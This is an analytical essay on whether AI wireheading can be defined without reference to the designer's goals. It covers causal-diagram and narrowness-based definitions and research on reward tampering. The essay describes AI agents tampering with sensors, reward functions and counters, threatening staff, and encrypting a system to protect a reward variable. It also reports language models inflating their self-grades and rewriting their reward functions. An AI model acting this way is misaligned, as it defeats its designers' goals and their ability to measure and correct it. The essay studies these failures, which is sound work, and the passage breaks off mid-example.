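# Can Wireheading Be Defined Without Reference to Values?

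## What wireheading is and what a syntactic definition would have to do

An AI agent wireheads when it raises its measured reward by taking control of the measurement instead of achieving what the measurement is meant to track. The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn it a higher number, called the reward. Designers choose the reward to represent success at a task. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one can alter its sensors so that they always report a 1.

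The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current through an electrode in their brains, neglecting food. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven later wrote about characters with the same habit and called them wireheads.

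Researchers mostly agree on which examples are wireheading but disagree about what those examples have in common. In particular, they have not settled whether a formal rule could identify wireheading from a description of the agent, its surroundings and its reward signal, with no mention of what anybody wants.

### The weather-controlling AI

In his 2019 post *Defining AI wireheading*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure and which gets reward for doing so. He considers it clear wireheading if the AI rewrites the internal counter that holds its reward, or alters the wire that feeds the counter. He also counts it as clear wireheading if the AI threatens the people who decide what goes on that wire, takes control of all the world's barometers and sets them to show high pressure, or builds a small dome round each barometer and pumps in extra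 air.

In the last case, the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which does raise the pressure. Armstrong still counts this as a failure of alignment, because someone who wanted higher pressure so that people could enjoy better weather did not want this. But he does not count it as wireheading, because the AI has changed the whole atmosphere, which the barometers were there to measure, rather than just interfering with the measurement.

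These cases rule out some simple definitions. Wireheading can't just mean making an instrument read falsely, because in four of the five clear cases every barometer correctly measures the air around it, even under the domes, where the pressure really is higher. Defining wireheading as interference inside the agent doesn't suit all the cases either. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, describes it as something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter, which fits the first case well but fits the barometer cases poorly.

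The pressure of the atmosphere as a whole rises only in the last of the six cases, and this feature sorts them correctly. But that pressure is what the designer asked for, so sorting the cases this way uses the designer's goal. A definition free of values would have to sort them the same way without using that goal.

### From the air to the number

The *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. For the weather AI, it includes the air pressure everywhere, along with the barometers, the wire, the staff and the chip that holds the counter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that for an agent in the real world, the state can be the physical state of the entire universe. The AI is then part of the state too. Researchers call such an agent *embedded* because it is part of the world it acts on, so its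 actions can affect its own sensors, memory and reward.

An *observation* is the information about the state that reaches the agent or its reward program, here a set of barometer readings. The *reward function* is the rule, usually a program, that turns this information into a number. It might average the readings, for example. The *measurement channel* is the whole chain of physical components from the sensor to the stored number. The readings are a *proxy* for atmospheric pressure, meaning a quantity that stands in for another because it is easier to obtain. Pressure may itself be a proxy if the designer really wants good weather.

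An action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The new state produces an observation *o* with probability *O*(*o* | *s′*), and the agent receives the reward *R*(*o*). A standard reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of these rewards. The atmosphere affects that sum only through *o*, so an action that raises only the readings is worth as much to the agent as one that raises them by the same amount by raising the pressure.

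A *causal diagram* draws the same set-up as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For the weather AI, the main path runs from the AI's action to the atmosphere, then to the air at the barometer, the reading, the wire and the counter. Since the AI is embedded, there are also arrows from its action straight to the later links. Everitt and colleagues, who use such diagrams, caution that a path from one variable to another means only that the first may affect the second, whereas the absence of a path means that it cannot. This matters for any definition built on such diagrams, because a diagram can show that an agent has no incentive to interfere with its reward but cannot by itself show that it has one.

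### Tampering, gaming and hacking

Tom Everitt, lead author on both papers just mentioned, replied to Armstrong in a comment beneath *Defining AI wireheading* that he had moved away from the word "wireheading" and now used different categories. The broadest is *reward hacking*, which covers every case where the reward the agent observes differs from its true reward or from how well it performs the task. Within it he distinguishes *gaming*, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, from *tampering*, where it modifies that process. Tampering may target the reward function, the observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback.

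The weather cases fit these categories fairly well. The carbon dioxide case is gaming (usually called *specification gaming*) because the rule rewards pressure and the AI produces it, so the fault lies in the rule. Resetting the barometers is tampering with observations, and threatening the staff is tampering with the people behind the signal. Everitt suggested translating Armstrong's idea of wireheading into his own vocabulary as "tampering with goal measurement".

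Distinguishing wireheading from other reward hacking matters partly because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They argue that most reward hacking seen today calls for a better-written reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design that prevents the agent from controlling the reward signal. They also prove a small result about how strong the incentive to manipulate can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a manipulating action that yields 1 is always available. If honest work earns at most *r* < 1 per step, then manipulating beats working by at least 1 − *r*, however heavily the agent discounts the future.

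Their experiment applies this to two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which performed a task and then graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news stories climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade had no effect on the reward, its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades determined the reward. So a good part of the inflation was overconfidence, and the link from grade to reward accounts for the rest. The models are small, the tasks are few, and a self-assigned grade is about the simplest possible measurement channel.

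Most real cases are harder to classify. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that the object looked grasped, and they list it with ordinary reward hacking. But Everitt and colleagues say we would intuitively call it input tampering if an agent put a picture in front of its camera, and the gripper did much the same with its own hand. Their 2021 paper is not entirely consistent on this either. It first distinguishes reward tampering from gaming, but later describes tampering with the reward function's inputs as a specific kind of gaming. Everitt's earlier comment had not counted tampering with observations as gaming.

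Usage remains loose in 2026. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour. They separate systems that satisfy the letter of a task from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment, but describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn to exploit during training and "specification gaming" for what they do once deployed, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a sales quota. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups two studies under "reward hacking", although it describes the phenomena they cover as related but distinct. One study found specification gaming in reasoning models. In the other, language models trained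 on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in under one per cent of trials.

Some of this disagreement is only about words. But if specialists classify the same gripper differently, they will also disagree about how to apply a definition that relies on their sense of what counts as "the process". This is part of the appeal of a formal rule.

### What makes a definition syntactic

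A *syntactic definition* of wireheading would be a yes-or-no test on a formal model of the agent, the world and the reward signal. The word "syntactic" comes from logic, where it describes a property that a reader can check from the form of an expression without knowing what the expression is about. No author discussed so far applies the word to wireheading. The nearest term is "value-agnostic", used in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* by Armstrong (2019), who doubts that any such definition exists.

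The mark of a syntactic definition is that it ignores the designer's goal. Write *M* for the model, *a* for the agent's action, and *D* for the definition, which returns yes or no. Then for any two goals *G* and *G′*,

*D*(*M*, *a*, *G*) = *D*(*M*, *a*, *G′*).

A syntactic definition must give the same verdict on two set-ups that share the model and differ only in what the designer wanted. Suppose the AI that sets all the world's barometers to show high pressure belongs to an instrument maker who wants every barometer to give a high reading once, to check that no needle sticks. The software, the barometers and the AI's action are unchanged, so the definition has to call both cases wireheading or neither, although most people would say that the instrument maker's AI has done its job.

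A definition can mention the reward function and still pass the test, as long as it does not appeal to what the reward function is for. The reward function is a program running on some computer, so a complete description of the world includes it.

Proposed definitions differ in how much they draw on beyond the bare model. The most austere kind would use the physical description alone. Africa and Ting's criterion comes close to this. They call an action "task-focused" if it affects the observation only through the state that it brings about, so that

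*O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) = *O*(*o* | *s′*),

and an agent wireheads when it picks an action outside this class to exploit the way observations arise. No goal appears in the equation. (They do define an intended reward, but they use it to measure how far the agent has strayed.)

The difficulty is deciding what to include in the state. If the modeller leaves out the barometers' settings, resetting them changes the reading but not the state, and the criterion correctly flags the action. But barometers are physical objects, so the modeller could also include their settings. Resetting them then changes the state, the reading follows from the new state in the ordinary way, and the action passes as task-focused. The domes pass too, as long as the state includes the air around each barometer. The verdict therefore depends on how the modeller separates the world from the instruments, and it is hard to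 see how to do that without some idea of what the instruments are for.

A more permissive kind of definition lets the designer add labels or assumptions to the physical description. In the version Everitt and colleagues propose, the designer labels some part of the world as the reward function and states the conditions under which it should work, such as that the agent does not edit the function's source code. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. They say that without these additions tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process), which specifies only states, actions and rewards. In their toy example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and certain tiles control how much reward each kind of object brings. Without the label on those tiles, stepping on one is an ordinary move.

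This kind of definition passes the same-verdict test if the labels are a fixed part of the model, because the verdict is then the same for every goal. It might not pass if designers choose the labels, since in practice designers with different goals would write different ones. The instrument maker, for example, would be unlikely to list "the AI leaves the barometers alone" among the conditions.

Finally, a definition may use the intended goal itself. Under Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring the goal instead of moving towards the goal. Definitions of this kind fit intuition most easily, but they fail the same-verdict test by design.

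### What a good definition must do

First, a syntactic definition has to get the clear cases right, classifying the counter, wire, threats, barometers and small domes as wireheading, but not the carbon dioxide. It need not settle every case. Armstrong expects some to be ambiguous, since the domes could grow until they enclose the planet.

A syntactic definition should also apply to any agent. Armstrong criticizes the "prescriptivist" approach, found in his own earlier work too, of setting up one situation, often with a causal diagram, and then declaring a particular violation of its causal assumptions to be wireheading. He accepts that such definitions are correct for the situations they describe, but they do not cover agents whose reward arrives by a different path.

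A syntactic definition also shouldn't require anyone to mark the measurement channel by hand, because a capable agent may find a link in the chain that its designer never thought to forbid. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 proposal is attractive because it needs no list of wireheading actions. Their agent holds two sets of beliefs about each state that an action might lead to: how likely it is to *receive* a given reward there, and how likely it is that the true goal would *assign* that reward. It may take the action only if the two probabilities match for every reward. An agent considering whether to reset the barometers would be nearly certain of receiving the top reward but much less certain that the true goal would assign it, so the rule excludes the action. However, the designer must supply a starting distribution over possible goals, which brings values back in, if only as a range of candidates.

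A syntactic definition must also be checkable. Ideally, Everitt and Hutter would have imposed a simpler condition, that the agent believe its action leaves the reward signal undistorted. But this is hard to check when the agent's internal model of the world is opaque, as in a neural network. They settled for the weaker comparison of probabilities because one can sometimes query an agent's probabilities directly.

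## Defining wireheading by where in the causal diagram the agent intervenes

The most direct way to meet these requirements is to look only at where the agent acts. A modeller draws the causal diagram, marks the nodes that carry the reward, and calls an action wireheading if it raises the reward through those nodes instead of through the state of the world. Africa and Ting sort cases this way when they tie wireheading to tampering with the observation channel.

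A comparison makes the rule precise. Let *W* be the nodes that count as world and *C* the nodes that count as channel. For an action *a*, let *R*(*a*) be the reward that follows. Let *R*ᵂ(*a*) be the reward that would have followed if *a* had changed only the nodes in *W* and left everything in *C* working as before. Then *a* is wireheading when

*R*(*a*) > *R*ᵂ(*a*).

If the weather AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, *R*(*a*) and *R*ᵂ(*a*) are equal, because the barometers are untouched and measure a real change. If it rewrites its counter, *R*(*a*) is high while *R*ᵂ(*a*) stays at the reward the weather alone would have produced.

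Once the modeller has settled *W* and *C*, this rule passes the same-verdict test. Nobody has to inspect the agent's reasoning, since only the effects of its action matter. Engineers can also act on the verdict, because an arrow from the agent to its reward register corresponds to something like write access to a piece of memory, and they can look for that access and remove it. Rules that flag any edit to a test file rest on the same idea.

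The diagram also helps predict which nodes an agent will try to influence. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal (something it pursues only as a means) to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. So it can only have such a goal for nodes on a path of arrows from its action to its reward.

### Six places to interfere

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) worked this idea out in detail in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. At each time *t*, AIXI takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, made up of an observation *o*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ. It considers every program that could be producing its experience, gives a program of length *l* the weight 2⁻ˡ, and chooses the actions with the highest expected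 reward. AIXI is *dualistic*: it stands outside its world and cannot affect its own parts. Majha and colleagues move those parts into the world a few at a time and call the result a *partially embedded* agent.

Their first diagram embeds only the percept. Its structural equations, which give each variable as a function of the variables that influence it, are

*s*ₜ = *f*ₛ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

*e*ₜ = (*o*ₜ, *r*ₜ) = *f*ₑ(*s*ₜ)

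*a*ₜ = *f*ₐ(*π*ₜ, past actions and percepts),

where *s*ₜ is the state, *π*ₜ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and chance may play a part in each function. The diagram has a green arrow from the action to the state, because the designer intends that influence, and red arrows from the action to the reward and the observation, because she does not. The colours come from Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. The equations and the arrows don't quite agree here. Read strictly, the second equation lets the action reach the percept only through the state, so the red arrows have no term of their own.

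In the second diagram, a human writes an initial reward function and an initial observation function, which turns states into observations. Both are now objects that the agent can change:

*O*ₜ = *F*ₒ(*O*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*R*ₜ = *F*ᵣ(*R*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The agent now has a motive to replace the reward function with one that maps every state to the maximum reward. It has no motive to tamper with its observations, because in this diagram the reward depends directly on the state. But real reward programs receive only an observation of the state. The third diagram therefore uses *r*ₜ = *R*ₜ(*o*ₜ), which gives the agent a motive to fake its observations.

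The fourth diagram follows Bill Hibbard's 2012 suggestion to base the reward on the agent's model of the world. A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt has a reason to close its eyes. A robot rewarded for believing the room is clean has no such reason, provided it updates its beliefs sensibly, because closing its eyes is no evidence that the dirt has gone. But if *r*ₜ = *R*ₜ(*b*ₜ), the robot may edit either the belief *b*ₜ, which is stored in memory, or the update routine *B*ₜ, the code that produces the belief. Majha and colleagues are unsure whether an agent that updates perfectly by Bayes' rule would have any reason to do this, although they give an example in which such an agent overwrites the stored result.

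| What the agent changes | How it does so | When it can have a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal *r*ₜ | Overwrites the number | In every diagram |
| Reward function *R*ₜ | Makes every input earn the maximum | Whenever the function is part of the world |
| Observation signal *o*ₜ | Makes every future observation the best one | When reward depends on observations, directly or through beliefs |
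| Observation function *O*ₜ | Makes every state produce the best observation | When reward depends on observations, directly or through beliefs |
| Belief *b*ₜ | Overwrites the stored belief | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update *B*ₜ | Makes every observation support the best belief | When reward depends on beliefs |

Everitt and Hutter give an example of interference with the reward signal. An automated system administrator notices that one variable in memory correlates almost perfectly with its reward. It changes the variable, then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the value again.

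### From the diagram to a definition

Majha and colleagues informally describe wireheading as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get maximal reward "without solving the designer's goal". Their formal definitions do not mention that goal and instead compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action after any history. Let *q* be the program that specifies an environment and *Π*(*q*) the set of all policies in it.

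An agent is dualistic if no causal arrow runs from its action to any node except the state, and *Π*ᴰ(*q*) is the set of policies for the dualistic agent. Any other agent is partially embedded, with the set of policies *Π*ᴾ(*q*). An environment is *non-simple* if neither of these sets equals *Π*(*q*). The two definitions are then:

- A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if *Π*ᴰ(*q*) ≠ *Π*ᴾ(*q*) holds for each non-simple environment *q*.
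- A partially embedded agent is *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if *Π*ᴰ(*q*) ∩ *Π*ᴾ(*q*) = ∅ holds for each non-simple environment *q*.

A vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead, because the two sets can still share policies, whereas a strongly vulnerable agent always does, because the sets share none. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear how to reliably tell the two kinds of agent apart.

Taken literally, the definitions need some repair. If "the set of policies" for an agent means every policy it could follow, the two sets may well be identical, since both agents choose among the same actions. The definitions need to compare the policies each agent would *choose*, as the paper's abstract does. Requiring a difference in "each non-simple environment" also seems too strict. If tampering is possible in an environment but would lose the agent more than it gains, both agents would choose the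 same policies there. The definition would then not count an agent as wireheading even if it tampered in every other environment. Requiring a difference in *some* environment would probably be better.

The definitions classify agents, but Majha and colleagues also classify actions by where the agent intervenes. They remark that an embedded agent is wireheading if it acts on nodes other than the state, and is not if it acts only on the state.

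They concede that the rule will count some actions a designer would welcome as wireheading. An agent might replace a badly written reward function with the right one, or improve its observation function and so collect better data. They find the second easier to imagine, because an agent has no obvious reason to correct its own reward function when no human is involved. Suppose that a barometer sticks and reads too low, and the weather AI repairs it. The repair raises the reading and the reward without changing the atmosphere. Under the rule, this counts as wireheading, just as bending the needle of a good barometer upwards would.

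### The gridworld experiments

A diagram can't show that an agent will use the routes open to it, so Majha and colleagues also ran simulations. They adapted a program from Aslanides's *AIXIJS* (2016) that runs approximations of AIXI in *gridworlds*, small boards of *N* × *N* tiles. The agent searches a maze for a dispenser, a tile that gives a reward with a fixed probability. In Aslanides's usual set-up, the agent receives −1 for each step between tiles and 100 each time the dispenser gives a reward. The agent plans by simulating many possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead, called its planning horizon.

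For his wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile. If the agent steps on it, the program replaces the reward in every later percept with the largest number feasible in JavaScript, about 10¹⁶. With a planning horizon of six steps, the agent first searches for the dispenser as usual. Once the blue tile comes within its horizon, it abandons the search and goes straight to the tile. Every action then brings the maximum reward, so the agent no longer has any incentive to do anything useful.

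Majha and colleagues used boards from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 and built three variants of the tile. The first replaces the reward function, so that every state earns the maximum reward. The second replaces all later observations, so that the agent appears to be surrounded by gold wherever it goes. The third replaces the observation function, so that every tile appears to contain gold. The simulated agents wireheaded in all three ways, as the diagrams had predicted. They sometimes failed to do so because their computing power was limited, but they wireheaded consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. The paper describes individual runs without giving rates, and the simulations did not include belief tampering.

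The results are good evidence that a capable reward maximizer will use such routes when it can see them, but weaker evidence that wireheading should be defined by where the agent intervenes. In the program, the blue tile is part of the board, and stepping on it is a move. Another programmer could describe the same run as a game with a magic square that makes gold follow the player, and the agent would then be playing well. The run counts as wireheading because the programmers treat the code that produces percepts as separate from the board.

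### Gao's list

Leo Gao's 2022 post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* sets out four things that people call wireheading, and it too sorts them largely by place:

- *Specification gaming*: the agent arranges the world to earn reward in an unintended way.
- *Reward function input tampering*: the agent makes the reward function see what it would see in a desirable world. Gao's examples are sensor tampering and virtual reality.
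- *Reward function tampering*: the agent changes the function itself. Gao's human example is meditation.
- *Wireheading*: the agent tampers directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, for example by setting the reward register. The human example is a drug that acts like dopamine.

The list follows the causal chain from the world to the inputs, the function and the signal. Input tampering covers both of Majha and colleagues' observation routes, but no entry covers their belief routes. Gao uses "wireheading" only for tampering with the signal, whereas Majha and colleagues use it for tampering with anything beyond the state. One commenter would group the three kinds of tampering together, because an agent that judges plans by its current model of what is valuable would reject them all. Another doubted that it would, because the agent's current values could favour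 a plan that interferes with the reward.

Gao's notes also reveal a problem for the definitions based on dualistic agents. He regards tampering with the function or the signal as a problem only for embedded agents. But he says that input tampering can arise for non-embedded agents too, because a reward function based on partial observations gives the same reward to two states that look the same. A dualistic weather AI could not edit its own percepts, but it could build domes round the barometers, since domes are ordinary objects in the world it acts on. An embedded AI that built them would be doing something a dualistic one would also do, so Majha and colleagues' definitions do not count this as wireheading, although it is one of Armstrong's clear cases.

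### Where the channel begins

Majha and colleagues acknowledge that there "remains a difficult modeling choice" about the boundary between state and observation. In their diagrams, the state contains every aspect of the world that the modeller has not assigned to another node. They loosely interpret the observation as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors.

Everitt and Hutter use a similar interpretation in their 2018 report, and their examples show how hard it is to apply. In one, a factory robot puts up coloured tape so that its reward function registers the task as done, which they list as corruption of the observation. In another, a vacuum cleaner points its sensors at the clean parts of a room, which they list under observations that mislead without direct modification. Yet the robot puts the tape in its surroundings, while the vacuum cleaner moves its own sensors.

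The weather AI makes the difficulty easy to see. Take a chain of four nodes:

air pressure *P* → air at the barometer *A* → reading *M* → reward *R*.

Let *d* be the extra pressure under a dome, *c* an offset that the AI gives the barometer, and *k* an amount that it adds to the counter. Measure pressure in hectopascals and take 1013 as normal. Then

*A* = *P* + *d*, *M* = *A* + *c*, *R* = *M* − 1013 + *k*.

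If the AI does nothing, *P* is 1013, the three extra terms are zero, and so is the reward. The AI can raise the reward to 10 by adding 10 to any one of *P*, *d*, *c* and *k*. Whether this is wireheading depends on where the world ends and the channel begins:

| Action | World ends at *P* | World ends at *A* | World ends at *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide (*P*) | No | No | No |
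| Pump air into domes (*d*) | Wireheading | No | No |
| Reset the barometers (*c*) | Wireheading | Wireheading | No |
| Rewrite the counter (*k*) | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading |

Only the first boundary gives Armstrong's verdicts. The equations give no reason to prefer it, because the dome and the offset each enter as a number added at one link. It seems right because the designer wanted higher pressure in the atmosphere. Suppose instead that a hospital uses the same system to maintain the pressure in its treatment chambers, each with a barometer inside. Only the goal has changed, as with the instrument maker's AI, but pumping in air is now the AI's job, so the part of the diagram that counts as the world should end at *A*.

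If the observation is whatever *directly* affects the sensor, then whether the dome counts as wireheading depends on how many nodes the diagram has. In a diagram where the air at the barometer affects the sensor directly, that air is part of the channel, so the dome is wireheading. If the modeller adds a node for the air inside the barometer's casing, the air under the dome affects the sensor only through that node. The air under the dome then belongs to the world, and the dome is no longer wireheading, even though the physical setup is the same.

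Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* gives a typical definition of this kind, in which the agent wireheads if it changes the measured value without changing the quantity being measured. But the causal chain doesn't determine which quantity that is. The reading depends on both the atmosphere and the air at the barometer, so it could be a measurement of either.

His case of the threatened staff raises a related problem. In Majha and colleagues' set-up, no human takes part once the agent is running, so the staff have no node. They are part of the state, and threatening them counts as acting on the world. The modeller can add a node for them, but must first recognize that they are part of the measurement.

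General theories of causation face a similar difficulty. *Causes and Explanations* defines when one event causes another in a model built from structural equations, and warns that the model's level of detail can significantly affect the answer. It describes the choice of variables as subjective and partly dependent on the model's purpose. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) finds the same definition "remarkably resilient" but stresses how much its results depend on the choice of model. For example, a story about a shattering bottle does not determine whether to use one variable for whether the bottle shatters or a separate variable for each moment at which it might.

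*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that modellers must justify their choices and begins to develop principles for doing so. Such principles might rule out a badly drawn diagram of the barometers. But principles for choosing variables would not select one of the three boundaries in the table, because all three use the same diagram.

### Would a finer diagram help?

A defender of the rule can reply that the diagram is too crude, because "air at the barometer" summarizes an enormous number of physical events. If the diagram had a node for every particle at every moment, the modeller would have no choice about what to group together, and physics would determine every arrow. Everitt and Hutter mention a similar proposal from Hutter's other work, in which the state gives the position of every atom in the universe and the observation specifies which part the agent observes.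 They call this distinction objective but mostly use the looser one.

The reply is right about the arrows. The diagram would have no missing nodes, so nobody could change a verdict by adding one. "Directly" would also have a fixed meaning, but not a useful one, because only the molecules striking the sensor at the last moment would affect it directly. The rest of the air under the dome would count as part of the world, so building a dome would not be wireheading.

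Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of the whole universe can be useless for prediction until it includes the observer's location. He imagines writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string. The string contains every finite sequence of digits, so if a finite sequence can describe our universe, the string contains that description, but nobody can use it without knowing where it is. Hutter is concerned with prediction, not wireheading, but a map of every particle has a similar gap, because it does not indicate which particles make up the agent's reward register.

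If the modeller also marks the register, we can trace the arrows back to everything that influences it, including the wire, the barometer, the air under the dome, the atmosphere and the sun that warms it. This shows which causes are nearer to the register, but not where the channel begins. The edge of the agent's own hardware would be a physical boundary, but the world's barometers lie outside it. A physical diagram also doesn't mark which influences are legitimate. Everitt and Hutter's method for finding misalignment asks whether the agent can "inappropriately" modify each signal, and we can't determine that from a list of particles and forces.

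Watching the system doesn't reveal the boundary either. As long as nobody interferes, *d*, *c* and *k* are zero, so *P*, *A* and *M* are always equal and the reward tracks all three perfectly. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes the same problem from the agent's side. When people send a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

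A complete physical description would include the designer's brain, and we might be able to infer from it which of the quantities she wanted to raise. But a definition that used that inference to draw the boundary would still depend on her goal.

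## Defining wireheading by how small a part of the world is affected

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong starts from a goal *G*, which may be implicit. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards *G*, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure *G* and will fail to do so afterwards. "Narrow" means that the channel is much smaller than whatever it measures. The definition does not specify where the channel begins.

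If wireheading is defined only by where the AI intervenes, repairing the stuck barometer counts as wireheading. Armstrong's definition avoids this by requiring that the channel fail afterwards. A repaired barometer measures the atmosphere better than before, so the AI can repair it without wireheading.

Armstrong looks at what the agent did and asks whether we can usefully describe some feature of the set-up as a narrow measurement channel. He doesn't name the channel in advance because each of the five clear-cut weather cases involves a different one.

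Armstrong also wants a definition that isn't too broad. He discusses an earlier one, which counts as wireheading any divergence between an agent's true utility (how good the outcome really is) and a substitute that it calculates from its model of the world. That covers nearly every case of Goodhart's curse, where maximizing a proxy stops serving the thing it stood for. One example is a school that teaches to the test, which maximizes test results but makes education somewhat worse. Armstrong wouldn't usually call this taking control of a narrow channel, because teachers drill pupils and have them memorize facts anyway. The carbon dioxide case can also fit the earlier definition, if the AI's model doesn't record which gases make up the air. Narrowness excludes it because the AI changes the whole atmosphere, which is as large as the thing the designer cared about, whereas the domes change only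 a little air around the instruments.

### Turning narrowness into a number

"Much smaller" suggests a ratio. Armstrong gives no formula, but a natural one is

*N*(*a*) = (size of the part of the world that *a* changes) / (size of the part that *G* concerns).

An action that raises the reward is then wireheading if *N*(*a*) falls below some threshold.

Suppose there are 10,000 barometers and the AI builds a one-cubic-metre dome around each, enclosing 10⁴ cubic metres of air in total. The atmosphere up to a height of 10 kilometres is about 5 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, so *N* is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. For the carbon dioxide, *N* is 1. The atmosphere has no definite top, but counting it up to 100 kilometres makes *N* for the domes only ten times smaller. Threatening a hundred members of staff, who together take up about seven cubic metres, gives roughly 10⁻¹⁸, and the counter gives an even smaller value.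 Almost any threshold below 1 therefore sorts the weather cases correctly, including the threatened staff, whom a causal diagram can easily leave out.

The numerator is hard to pin down because it depends on which changes count. Raising the pressure in the domes by 10 hectopascals takes about 120 kilograms of air from outside, which very slightly lowers the pressure everywhere else. If every change counts, the domes affect the whole atmosphere too, and their *N* is 1.

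Researchers have met the same problem in trying to build *low-impact* AI, which would do its task while changing little else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call it the fundamental challenge of the approach: physically, everything an AI does or doesn't do has effects, and these compound over time. One of their remedies is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let *V*ᵥᵥ be the list of their values in a world *w*, and let *X* mean that someone has switched the AI on. The AI's impact is then

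*R* = max over *w* of | *P*(*V*ᵥᵥ | *X*) − *P*(*V*ᵥᵥ | not *X*) |,

the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any such list. Moving a few atoms makes almost no difference to these probabilities, but taking over the world would. A similar device would help with the domes. If we record the pressure in each cubic metre to the nearest hectopascal, the missing 120 kilograms no longer register.

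Somebody still has to choose what to record. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, causing the planets' orbits to deviate significantly within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) makes a similar point with a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can undo the change by refilling the bucket. Undoing it is difficult if they need the exact balance of salts, and impossible if the water came from a dead husband's last bath.

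Victoria Krakovna, who works on side effects, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. But commenters on the bucket post disagreed about how much information about values such a measure needs. Michael Cohen suggested considering many possible goals at once. Few of them depend on particular atoms, but many would be harder to achieve if an expensive mixture of salts were lost, so a measure based on them could count that loss as larger without consulting anyone's preferences. This might work for the salts, but it would not help with the bath water, which matters to one person but has little effect on almost any other goal.

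These difficulties matter less for a test for wireheading than for a measure of impact. An impact measure has to catch every kind of disaster, whereas *N* only has to separate very small effects from very large ones. With a gap of fifteen orders of magnitude, even crude counting may be enough. A standard list of quantities, kept the same for all goals, would also pass the same-verdict test.

### Taking the goal out of the denominator

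The denominator is a more serious problem because it depends on *G*. If the goal concerns only the air around the barometers, as it did in the hospital's treatment chambers, the denominator shrinks from the volume of the atmosphere to 10⁴ cubic metres. *N* then rises to 1, so the same pumping no longer counts as wireheading.

The definition could replace the part of the world the goal is about with everything the agent can affect, or with everything that varied with the reward during training. For a weather AI that trained in ordinary weather and can change the whole atmosphere, both are roughly the size of the atmosphere, so the same actions still count as wireheading.

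Both have awkward consequences. What an agent can affect depends on its power. If the weather AI could act as far away as Neptune, the denominator would be about 4 × 10³⁸ cubic metres and the carbon dioxide would score about 10⁻²⁰. That is far below the domes' original score, so a threshold that counted the domes as wireheading before would now count the carbon dioxide as wireheading. Training data contain by-products. A commenter on Armstrong's definition pointed out that thicker air lets less cosmic radiation reach the ground, so radiation would vary with the reward even though the designer never meant to control it.

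Two further examples are harder for either substitute to handle. In one, an AI has to keep a single battery at five volts and gets its reward from a voltmeter. The battery takes up 10 cubic centimetres and the voltmeter 500. The AI can affect a workshop of 1,000 cubic metres, but during training only the battery and the voltmeter varied with the reward. The AI can charge the battery or reset the voltmeter.

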